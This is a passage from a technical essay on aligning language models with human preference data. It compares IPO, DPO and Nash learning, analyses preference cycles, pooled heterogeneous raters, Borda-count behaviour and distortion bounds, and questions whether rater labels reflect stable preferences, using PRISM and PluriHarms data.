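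To train a policy this way from stored pairs, a developer needs a loss that doesn't involve the unknown win rates. Define

h_π(y, y') = log[ π(y)/π_ref(y) ] − log[ π(y')/π_ref(y') ],

which measures how far the policy has shifted its odds towards y, compared with the reference policy. From the formula for the best policy, h_π(y, y') should equal ( p*(y ≻ μ) − p*(y' ≻ μ) )/τ for every pair. A developer who knew the win rates could minimise the squared difference between the two sides.

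Azar and colleagues prove that a single label can stand in for the difference in win rates, with 1 meaning that the rater chose y and 0 that the rater chose y'. This is surprising, because the average label on a pair is p*(y ≻ y'), which is a different number from the difference in win rates. The substitution works because h_π is a term for y minus a term for y'. When one multiplies out the square, each term meets the label only on average over all possible opponents, and that average is a win rate. Each stored pair counts in both orders, once with a label of 1 and once with 0, and the loss simplifies to

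( h_π(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ) )².

DPO always gains by pushing h_π higher. IPO has a fixed target of 1/(2τ), and the loss rises again if the policy overshoots it.

The proof requires both outputs in a pair to be independent draws from the same μ. Many real datasets break this condition, including the summarisation data that paired models' summaries with human ones. On such pairs, minimising the IPO loss does not exactly maximise the win rate. The target is also the same for every pair, whether raters would split 99 to 1 or 51 to 49. The policy can learn how evenly raters would split only if similar pairs receive conflicting labels.

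IPO may be closer to reward modelling than it seems. Azar and colleagues describe a simulation with four outputs, in which the first three form a cycle that includes one 99% preference, and the fourth beats each of them 75% of the time. They report that, with τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth output while DPO favoured the output with the 99% win. They attribute the difference to the lopsided preference, but this can't be the whole explanation. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) restates an old theorem that a Bradley–Terry model with unrestricted scores ranks outputs by their average win rate against the distribution that supplied their opponents. If all four outputs are equally common, the fourth has an average win rate of 69% and the next best about 50%, so the exact DPO optimum also favours the fourth. The reported result must come from unequal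 sampling or from training that had not reached the optimum.

Reward models, DPO and IPO all rank outputs by their win rate against μ, p*(y ≻ μ), when data is plentiful and the pairs are drawn from μ. The methods differ in how much extra probability they give an output for a given win rate.

### How the baseline decides the winner

A win rate is measured against a baseline. If outputs have underlying scores, the choice of baseline doesn't affect their ranking, because an output with a higher score does better against every baseline. Without such scores, which output ranks best can depend on the baseline used.

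Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. Comparing an output with itself counts as a tie, or 50%.

| Baseline | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Best output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always writes A | 50% | 30% | 70% | C |
| Always writes B | 70% | 50% | 30% | A |
| Always writes C | 30% | 70% | 50% | B |
| Writes each a third of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | All tie |

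A small change in the baseline breaks the tie in the last row. If the baseline writes A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each, C has the highest win rate, at 52%. With a baseline that always writes B, a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, IPO's optimal policy writes A 87% of the time. Raters would prefer C to that policy's output about 65% of the time.

This could mislead a team that measures each new model against the previous one. Starting from a model that writes A, the team would train one that writes C, then one that writes B, and then one that writes A again, and each new model would beat its predecessor 70% of the time.

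This can happen without a cycle. In the earlier example, B beats both R and G, but R has a higher win rate than B against a baseline that always writes G (90% versus 55%).

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues avoid choosing a baseline by looking for a policy that holds up against all of them. Their objective is

max_π min_{π'} p*(π ≻ π').

One can choose the policy π that does best against its own worst opponent, the policy π' that beats it most often. This defines a game between two policies whose win rates add up to 1. If policies can randomise, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a solution. When both players adopt it, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. Since the game treats both players alike, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes the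 goal as "non-domination" rather than maximising a utility that nobody observes.

The idea predates its use in language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang, Liu and Jin with bringing it to reinforcement learning from preferences earlier that year. In voting theory, the same solution is called a maximal lottery.

In the 70% cycle, suppose a policy writes A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Against this policy, the win rates of the three outputs are

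- A: 0.5 + 0.2(b − c)
- B: 0.5 + 0.2(c − a)
- C: 0.5 + 0.2(a − b)

None of them exceeds one half only if b is at most c, c is at most a, and a is at most b, so all three must be equal. The equilibrium policy therefore writes each output a third of the time, and every possible opponent ties with it.

For language models, Munos and colleagues penalize each player for moving away from the reference policy. They prove that this version of the game has exactly one equilibrium. The penalty weakens the guarantee, because the equilibrium policy does at least as well as its opponent only after both players' penalties are counted. An opponent that moves further from the reference policy may now win more than half the time.

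A policy that always trains to beat its latest version can keep circling instead of reaching the equilibrium, as in the example of the three successive models. Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, instead trains the policy against a blend of the current and reference policies. At each step, the current policy writes one output and the blend writes another. A preference model estimates the probability that a rater would choose the first, and this estimate is the reward. The policy then becomes more likely to write outputs that beat the blend. In the idealised setting, where the algorithm can adjust each output's probability separately, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The latest policy itself converges, whereas many older algorithms for games are guaranteed to converge only in the average of all past policies, and keeping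 many copies of a language model takes a lot of storage.

IPO can also find a Nash equilibrium if its baseline changes during training. Calandriello and colleagues showed in 2024 that minimising the IPO loss on freshly collected pairs amounts to finding one through self-play, according to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2026). On a stored dataset, IPO optimises against whatever baseline produced the data.

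### Evidence from trained models

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat a conventionally trained policy in 59.8% of comparisons. Against the same policy, pure self-play won 48.9%, roughly a tie, and a policy trained only to beat the fixed reference policy won 14.8%.

I would not read the last figure as strong evidence against fixed baselines, because the policy trained against the reference policy beat the reference policy 94.3% of the time, while self-play beat it 98.3% of the time.

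A policy that trains against one opponent should beat that opponent most reliably, so the gap suggests a difficulty in training or a mismatch between the preference model and the judge. Munos and colleagues don't claim that the experiment shows one method is better, partly because the conventional policy learned from a reward model and the others learned from a preference model.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea without retraining the policy. The policy writes 128 candidate answers, and the system computes an equilibrium among them. Its answers had an expected win rate of 68.0% against the human-preferred answers in the dataset, 4.0% higher than when a Bradley–Terry reward model picked the candidate. Retraining with Nash-MD raised the share of draws from 42.3% to 59.0%, mostly by turning losses into draws, but did not increase outright wins. This is consistent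 with the objective, which only requires the policy to avoid losing, but it may disappoint a developer who wanted better answers.

### Models that compare vectors

A preference model that reads two outputs together can represent any pattern of preferences, but it has to read every pair. It may also give a different answer when the outputs swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each output a short list of numbers, a vector, instead of a single score. In the simplest version, output y has the vector (a, b), output y' has the vector (a', b'), and

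p(y ≻ y') = σ( a·b' − b·a' ).

Swapping the outputs reverses the sign of the expression in brackets, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. If the second number is 1 for every output, the expression becomes a − a', which gives the Bradley–Terry model. Without that restriction, three vectors of length 0.99, spaced 120 degrees apart, reproduce the 70% cycle. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with more than two numbers can represent any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 for a finite number of outputs.

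The two-number version can't represent a three-output cycle together with a fourth output that beats all three. To lose to the fourth output, the three vectors would all have to lie within the same half-turn of its vector, and vectors within a half-turn of each other can't form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that vectors with more numbers can represent this case, but that for any fixed length, some cycle can't be represented together with an output that beats all its members. Their model adds an ordinary score difference to the vector term, so an output with a high enough score can beat everything in a cycle.

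On RewardBench 2, a test in which models pick the best of several answers, the benefit was small. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the Bradley–Terry model scored 70.10%, the best vector model 70.08% and the combined model 70.95%. With a 2-billion-parameter base, the scores were 55.93%, 56.40% and 57.63%. These gains are weak evidence about cycles, because a test with designated correct answers mostly measures whether a model can identify them. The vector term also can't be read as a measure of how cyclic the preferences are, because that would require the vectors to average to zero, and Huang and colleagues found that theirs did not. Both teams constructed data containing cycles and showed that their models can learn them, but this doesn't establish whether human choices contain cycles.

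### Cost

Dropping the score makes both computation and learning more demanding. Comparing every pair of 128 candidates takes 8,128 comparisons, while a reward model computes only 128 scores. Vector models avoid most of this extra computation because the network processes each output once and the remaining arithmetic takes little compute. IPO also avoids it because it trains on stored pairs without a separate model.

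A general preference model needs more data than a Bradley–Terry model. Under Bradley–Terry, labels on A against B and B against C determine the prediction for A against C. A general preference model has to learn that third probability from labels on the pair itself or on similar pairs. With one label per pair, a developer may reasonably prefer a slightly wrong model that needs less data. The small differences on RewardBench 2 somewhat support that choice.

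### Random answers

In a cycle, the equilibrium policy gives different answers to the same question, which seems undesirable for medical advice, for example. Language models already sample their answers, but a better reply is that the equilibrium randomises only when no output beats every other. Halpern and colleagues explain that if such an output exists, the equilibrium without a penalty always writes it. In a cycle, a policy that always writes A is predictable, but raters would choose C over A 70% of the time.

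Randomising also makes the policy less sensitive to small changes in the data. If raters choose A over B 72% of the time instead of 70%, a Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of each pair gives A the highest score, and a policy trained to maximise that score without a penalty always writes A. The equilibrium changes only slightly, to about 32% for A, 32% for B and 35% for C.

A drawback of the same rule is that an output that beats every alternative 51% of the time gets all of the probability, just as it would if it won 99% of the time. The equilibrium therefore doesn't reflect how popular each output is. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a more general result that no smooth, learnable way of turning pairwise preferences into payoffs can guarantee in general that a chosen target policy is the only equilibrium, even if the Bradley–Terry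 model holds.

### Whether a baseline is less arbitrary than a score

This view replaces an invented score with a baseline that may be arbitrary, but a developer can name the baseline and test claims about it. For example, new raters could refute the claim that raters prefer this model to last month's 60% of the time, whereas a score of 3.2 has no meaning outside the scoring model that produced it.

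When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, reward models also depend on a baseline, although it is easier to overlook. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted scores reproduce each output's average win rate against the distribution that supplied the training pairs, and that changing this distribution can change the scores. A preference model with unlimited data and capacity doesn't have this problem, because the probability that raters choose A over B is the same however often the pair appears. With limited data, its estimates will still be more accurate for kinds of pairs that are common in the data.

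Nash learning removes the fixed baseline, but some arbitrary choices remain, because the penalty depends on a reference policy and the equilibrium depends on which outputs are available. Adding an exact copy of A to the 70% cycle leaves the equilibrium essentially unchanged, since the two copies share A's third of the probability. But a baseline that samples all four outputs equally often produces A's text half the time, which makes C the best output against it. Halpern and colleagues warn that a near-copy can still change the Nash equilibrium, no matter how close it is to the original.

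They also describe a result that favours the equilibrium. Suppose each rater gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each output and chooses between outputs according to the Bradley–Terry model with sharpness η. Since the labels don't reveal the benefits, any method can produce a policy whose average benefit is well below the best possible. When η is large, the best achievable average is, in the worst case, about η/2 times the equilibrium policy's average, and no method that uses only these anonymous comparisons can guarantee a smaller ratio. For a policy that always produces the output with the highest fitted score, the worst-case ratio is at least about η. The theorem is a good reason to use Nash learning when raters differ, but it gives less support to the view that raters have no scores, because it assumes that every rater has them.

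## The view that the data pool many raters with different preferences

A majority cycle doesn't prove that raters lack scores. Each rater may have a score for every output and choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, while different raters have different scores. The dataset mixes their labels together, usually without names, so the preference probability is an average over raters h:

p*(y ≻ y' | x) = E_h[ σ( r_h(x, y) − r_h(x, y') ) ].

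Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that Luce and other founders of choice theory modelled the choices of individuals. Standard training applies their formula to a whole population, as though it were one person.

### Why a pool of Bradley–Terry raters need not fit Bradley–Terry

Imagine that half the raters think A is much better than B and C, which they like equally. They choose A over either one 90% of the time. The other half like A and B equally and choose either one over C 90% of the time. Each half fits the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Together they choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 90% of the time. But under a single Bradley–Terry model with the same two 70% rates, A would beat C only 84.5% of the time, because the odds multiply. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general,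 a single Bradley–Terry model can't represent a mixture of Bradley–Terry models.

With only two outputs, a Bradley–Terry model always fits, but the result can be more misleading. Say 70% of raters favour A by a score difference of 1, and 30% favour B by 4. The larger group chooses A 73.1% of the time and the smaller group 1.8% of the time, so A wins

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 ≈ 51.7%

of comparisons. The fitted model gives A the higher score, by about 0.07. But the average score difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so B has the higher average score.

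The logistic curve causes this reversal because it flattens out. A score difference of 1 moves the choice probability 23 percentage points away from 50%, and a difference of 4 moves it only 48 points, so a preference four times as strong has about twice the effect on the data. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same problem in the standard method, which can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

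Collecting more anonymous labels for this pair would not help. If every rater favoured A by 0.07, A would also win 51.7% of the time, and in that population A would have the higher average score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this result for raters who make no errors, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous choice curve.

Whether choosing A is a mistake depends on what the scores measure. The smaller group's 4-point preference for B means only that its members choose B 98.2% of the time. They may care a great deal, or they may just be more attentive than the others. If they are just more attentive, averaging the scores gives them extra weight without showing that B would benefit anyone more. Shirali and colleagues defend averaging by pointing out that a constant can be added to any rater's scores without changing the preferences they fit.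 They prove that any rule combining raters' scores for each output separately must be a weighted sum if it is to rank outputs the same way under every set of scores that fits the preferences. They consider equal weights the natural choice, but accept that how to combine people's interests is a social and policy question.

Three consistent raters can also produce a majority cycle. If the first ranks three outputs A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B, then two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The cycle remains if each rater scores the outputs 2, 1 and 0 in order of preference and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, although each majority shrinks from 66.7% to 52.7%. It would disappear if choice probabilities were linear in score differences, because all three outputs have the same average score.

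*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that with three raters, the chance of a majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of outputs grows. This result can't hold for raters who mostly agree, so it is not evidence about how common cycles are in real data. It does mean that a cycle in pooled labels is weak evidence that any individual rater is inconsistent.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

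*Distributional Preference Learning*, the 2024 paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues, uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data. The rater's identity is one example. Another is whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness, if the data don't record it.

They showed that reward-model training on such data ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for each opponent it beats on each ballot. For preference pairs, the normalised Borda count of y is p*(y ≻ μ), its average win rate against the behaviour policy, so this is the same theorem about average win rates as in the previous section. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

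The proof starts at the minimum of the loss, where a small change in any one output's score leaves the loss unchanged. This happens only if the model's predicted win rate for that output, averaged over opponents, equals the true one. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so the output with the higher score must have the higher true win rate.

Borda counts reward broad acceptability over strong support from some raters. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equal groups of raters and summaries of three lengths:

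| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average score | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average score but the highest Borda count, so DPO ranks it first, though it wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with either alternative. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO's optimal policy would write the medium summary 33.6% of the time, compared with 26.4% for a policy based on average scores. This gap arises more because DPO fails to reflect the strong preferences for the other two summaries than because it promotes the medium one.

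The ranking can also depend heavily on how often raters see each output. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally sized groups of raters judge three outputs. One group scores them 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4. The second output has the highest average. If the first two outputs are equally common in the data and the third makes up 2% of it, DPO ranks the second output above the first. Raising the third output's share to 4% reverses that order, even with unlimited labels.

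Shirali and colleagues looked for similar reversals in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using scores they estimated for groups of respondents. Changing how often each answer appeared as an opponent could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top answer on 136. On the other 80% of questions, no change in sampling altered the ranking. In half of the affected cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. This is decent evidence that the examples aren't flukes, but the respondents were answering survey questions rather than comparing model outputs, and the scores depend on an assumed choice formula.

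### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average benefit a training method can lose by ignoring these differences. They proved the results on average benefit that closed the previous section, using a model in which rater h chooses y over y' with probability

σ( η · ( u_h(y) − u_h(y') ) ).

Here u_h(y) is the rater's score for y, between 0 and 1, and η is the same sharpness as before. A method's distortion is the worst case, over all populations, of the ratio

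(best average score of any allowed policy) / (average score of the policy the method produces),

with unlimited labels. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 that it may achieve only half the best average.

Without any limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy, Nash learning has a distortion of exactly

D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

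which gives the earlier figure of about η/2 when η is large. For reward-model training, the earlier lower bound of about η comes with an upper bound of D(η)². The same bounds apply to DPO, which has the same optimal policy. The table converts these bounds into the share of the best possible average score that each method is certain to achieve.

| η | How often a rater chooses an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Reward model or DPO |
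| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 92% | At least 85% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | At least 16% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% | At least 4% |

D(η) measures how far the logistic curve departs from a straight line. It is the curve's steepest slope, which is η/4 at a score difference of zero, divided by the curve's rise between differences of 0 and 1, which is σ(η) − 1/2. For η = 5, this is 1.25/0.493 ≈ 2.53. A very weak preference can therefore move the win rate 2.53 times as much, per unit of score difference, as the strongest possible one.

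To prove that some loss is unavoidable, Gölz and colleagues construct a population that exploits this difference. With η = 5, about 2.5% of raters could score A at 1 and every other output at 0, while the remaining 97.5% score A at 0 and every other output at 0.01. Every pair then splits 50–50. A's average score is about 2.53 times that of any other output, but if each rater labels only one pair, no method can tell which output is A.

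This example also shows that a large distortion ratio need not mean a large loss. A's average score is only 0.025 out of a possible 1, so choosing another output loses about 0.015. A developer would have to know something about real raters' scores to judge how much the worst case matters.

Nash learning does better because its policy wins at least half the time against every allowed opponent, including the policy with the best average score. Gölz and colleagues therefore need to convert a win rate into average scores only once, which introduces one factor of D(η). A reward model compares the two policies indirectly, through their win rates against the outputs in the dataset, so the proof needs two conversions, which produce the square in the upper bound.

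A limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy leaves Nash learning's guarantee unchanged, but reward-model training can then have a distortion that grows exponentially with η. Take η = 5 and three outputs:

| Group | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% of raters | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of raters | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Raters choose A over B 71% of the time, and A's average score is more than six times B's. But if C makes up 99% of the outputs in the dataset, the fitted scores for A and B depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. B beats C 3.6% of the time, because a few raters like B a lot, and A beats C 3.2% of the time. The reward model therefore ranks B above A. If the reference policy almost never writes C and the limit prevents a large change from that policy, training will favor B. Nash learning, which compares A and B directly, favors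 A.

The example requires an output that dominates the dataset and is almost absent from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward-model training can be when the behaviour policy and the reference policy are the same. They prove that the distortion of reward-model training can be unlimited, even for a fixed η, if the two outputs in a pair are not drawn independently. They raise this as a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and samples new and highly ranked models more often.

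### What labels without names cannot recover

*Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows why developers can't use anonymous two-way choices to split the pool into types of rater and learn a separate score function for each. If half the raters have some set of scores and the other half have the same scores with the signs reversed, every pair splits 50–50, exactly as it would if every rater were indifferent to everything. Gölz and colleagues note that statisticians had already established related results for mixtures of ranking models, in work going back to 2016.

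Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that rankings of three or more outputs can identify the types, even if the rankings are incomplete. To see why a third output helps, suppose half the raters score A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them at −2, 0 and 2. If they pick the best of the three under Luce's axiom, they choose B only 12% of the time, because half of them favour A and the other half favour C. Indifferent raters would choose B a third of the time.

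Knowing that two labels came from the same person can also help. In this polarised population, a rater chooses both A over B and B over C 39.5% of the time, compared with 25% for indifferent raters. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the distribution of types under mild structural conditions.

Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to correct DPO without identifying the types. They approximate the pooled probability as

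σ(m) + ½ · σ''(m) · V,

where m is the average score difference, V is its variance across raters, and σ'' is the second derivative of the logistic curve. In the 70–30 example, m = −0.5 and V = 5.25. If everyone had the average preference, A would win 37.8% of comparisons. The correction raises this to 52.9%, close to the true rate of 51.7%. A model that includes it can therefore explain A's narrow majority while giving B the higher average score.

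Repeated labels from the same rater reveal the variance. In this example, a randomly chosen rater who judged the pair twice, independently, would choose A both times 37.4% of the time, while two different raters would both choose A only 26.7% of the time. The method requires the rater to judge the pair afresh the second time, which is doubtful if they remember their first judgement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also considers repeated labels, and separates lasting disagreement between raters from cases where a rater has no strict preference, which anonymous forced choices don't distinguish.

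If a developer can get a label from every type of rater on every pair, Shirali and colleagues prove that a DPO-style loss can recover the policy with the best average score, allowing for the usual penalty. The loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree. The chance that everyone independently chooses y is the product of their individual probabilities, and so is the chance that everyone chooses y'. Dividing one product by the other gives

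exp( Σ_u [ r_u(y) − r_u(y') ] ),

where u runs over the types. Unanimous labels therefore follow a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are the sums of everyone's scores.

Unanimity can be very rare. In the 70–30 example, seven raters from the larger group and three from the smaller would all agree about once in 10,000 comparisons. When they did, they would favour B by 148 to 1. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must discard every pair on which raters disagree. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the labels but takes more computation.

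They also tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model, with simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. Ordinary training produced a reward model that agreed with the average score on 89.6% of test pairs and a DPO policy that agreed on 67.4%. With unanimous labels, these figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7%. Both gains are 4.3 percentage points, much smaller than the 22.2-point gap between the reward model and the DPO policy. The simulation also resampled each group's labels until all three agreed, which would be expensive with people.

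Response times are also informative, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that choices and response times together can recover the population's average preference without rater identities. The proof assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence before choosing. If some need more, their caution could be mistaken for a weak preference.

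### Voting criteria and a defence of standard training

Other criticisms of reward models come from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions. Under one common criterion, an output that beats every other by majority vote should rank first. Standard training can violate this, as in the earlier example where B beat both R and G but R received the highest score.

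Near-duplicate answers cause another problem because, like the copy of A in the earlier example, they count as extra opponents. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer then has to decide which differences in wording matter.

Reward models can even contradict a unanimous preference. This can't happen when every output has a separate score, but a network computes all its scores from shared parameters. If a model could score answers only by length, and raters usually preferred shorter ones, it would give the shorter answer a higher score even on a pair where everyone chose the longer one. Real networks use richer features, but Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that richer models can also fail this way.

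Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works so well in practice, despite failing such basic tests, because developers usually collect only one label per pair. They assume that for each prompt, exactly one rater compares each pair of outputs, though different raters may judge different pairs. They then prove that an output that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the highest score, and that if the labels form a consistent ranking, the reward model reproduces it. Because each comparison is a single win or loss, an output's Borda count depends only on how many opponents it beat, so an output that beat all of them must come first.

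The condition roughly holds for many datasets. It holds for prompts with only two outputs and one label, and for the InstructGPT rankings, where one rater's ranking of a prompt's outputs determines the label on every pair. It fails for datasets such as HelpSteer3-Preference, which collect several judgements per pair, unless the developer first combines them into one label.

The theorem is a weak defence even where the condition holds, because the majority on each pair is just one rater's choice. If each pair in the example with B, R and G gets one independent label, B beats both R and G with probability 0.6 × 0.55 = 33%, while R beats both B and G with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. So the reward model is more likely to rank R alone at the top than to rank B there, even though B is the population's majority winner.

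The proof also gives every output its own score, but in a network with shared parameters, labels from different raters on similar pairs influence the same scores, so their preferences are pooled again. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule "largely incidental" and attribute it to the cost of hiring more than one rater per pair.

For datasets with several labels per pair, they propose training on the majority vote alone. The reward model then ranks outputs by how many others each one beats (the Copeland rule), which always puts a majority winner first. With enough raters per pair, it would choose B in the example above. But this loses even more information about strong preferences. In the 70–30 example, A's 51.7% win rate would become a unanimous preference for A, although B has the higher average score. The medium-length summary would also come first, with a much larger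 lead than before. A developer therefore can't satisfy both the majority criterion and the goal of maximising the average score.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that a policy should sometimes reflect the minority's preference. If 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, the policy could produce the two answers in those proportions. They prove that with more than two outputs, a policy can match every pairwise split in this way only if a single Bradley–Terry model fits the whole pool.

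## The view that a label may not report a preference at all

The views so far all treat a label as a sign of somebody's preference, an assumption that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question in *Position*. They split the standard account of a label into three assumptions: the rater has a preference, the task captures it, and combining many labels recovers the signal. Researchers who study pooled raters dispute the third. Ghafouri and colleagues dispute the first two and argue that developers should examine them first, because no voting rule or reward model can recover a preference that raters didn't have.

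In one notation, a rater's preference on a pair can be 1 (for y), 0 (for y') or ∅ (no preference). The rater's answer depends on this preference and on conditions such as the wording of the question, the order of the outputs and the time of judging. One answer under one set of conditions isn't enough to determine which of the three values the preference had.

They sort answers into four kinds:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds because the task demands it.
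- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind.
- A measurement artefact reflects a failure of the task, for example when a rater misreads the scale or skips the text.
- A genuine preference reflects something the rater values, so it should survive a repeat of the question or a change in its wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat these as regions of a spectrum, and they accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. They worry more about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support. They also note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating the question would not reveal this, because both raters could answer with perfect consistency while disagreeing about the word's meaning rather than the outputs.

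### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The idea of a non-attitude comes from political science. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, their answers varied almost randomly from one interview to the next. Converse concluded that many of them had no real opinion and answered anyway. The term "non-attitude" dates from a 1970 essay, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*. Other researchers replied that vague questions can produce the same pattern among people with stable opinions. Their explanation resembles Thurstone's in assuming a fixed value that the researcher observes with error.

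The idea that preferences are constructed comes from the psychology of decisions. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) reviews evidence that people give systematically different answers when researchers ask for the same preference in different ways. He asks of preferences under these conditions, "in what sense do they exist?" In a well-known example, people compare a bet with a good chance of a small prize to one with a small chance of a large prize. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had a fixed ranking of the bets, choosing and pricing should both reveal it.

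A constructed preference can still be useful for training. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. But the 75% depends on the mix of contexts as well as on the rater and the two outputs. Suppose a rater chooses A 90% of the time when the instructions mention safety and 60% of the time when they don't. The overall figure is 75% if the dataset contains equal numbers of both, and it would change if the developer rewrote the instructions.

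### Tests on PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers by comparing the scores that the same person gave to pairs of similar items. Ordinary preference datasets rarely include people who judged the same or similar material more than once, so the team used PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people score how harmful prompts are. Both use 100-point scales. The team called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

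Both figures include differences that may have been reasonable. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies, so in the rest the person was scoring different text. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold gives a rate of 54.9% among 43,933 pairs, and the paper doesn't reconcile this with the 19.9%.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four pairs, the prompts differed in ways the researchers expected to affect the scores. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps. The prompts in the other three pairs made the same request in different words. On those three, people's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

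The larger gaps were less common for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs (5.0%) than for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems (24.2%). One person scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. That difference looks like a reaction to wording, but one version also scored 14.9 points higher on average, so many raters may have thought that version was actually worse. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

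In a cleaner test, PRISM also found 44 cases in which the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to an identical reply to the same prompt from the same model. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt.

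Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions can't show how common non-attitudes are, because they selected the cases for their inconsistency. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. They classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, having already judged that such exchanges give people little to have a preference about.

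It is also unclear how much we can infer about pairwise choices from unstable scores. Someone who gives a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next may just be using the scale differently. If they add 50 points to every reply, their choice between any two replies stays the same. But someone whose scores never move by more than five points could still keep switching between replies that they score at about 70 and 72. Scoring and choosing can also produce different rankings in the same person, as Slovic argues.

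The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is closer to what developers collect, because participants chose between two answers both times. They kept their slight preferences less often than their strong ones, so the researchers used only the 291 strong preferences to train and test their reward model.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but "inconsistent" has a different meaning here. The team grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, compared with random groups of prompts that person had scored. By this measure, someone who scores mild privacy questions at 10 and serious violations at 90 may count as inconsistent, while someone who scores every privacy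 prompt at 60 counts as consistent.

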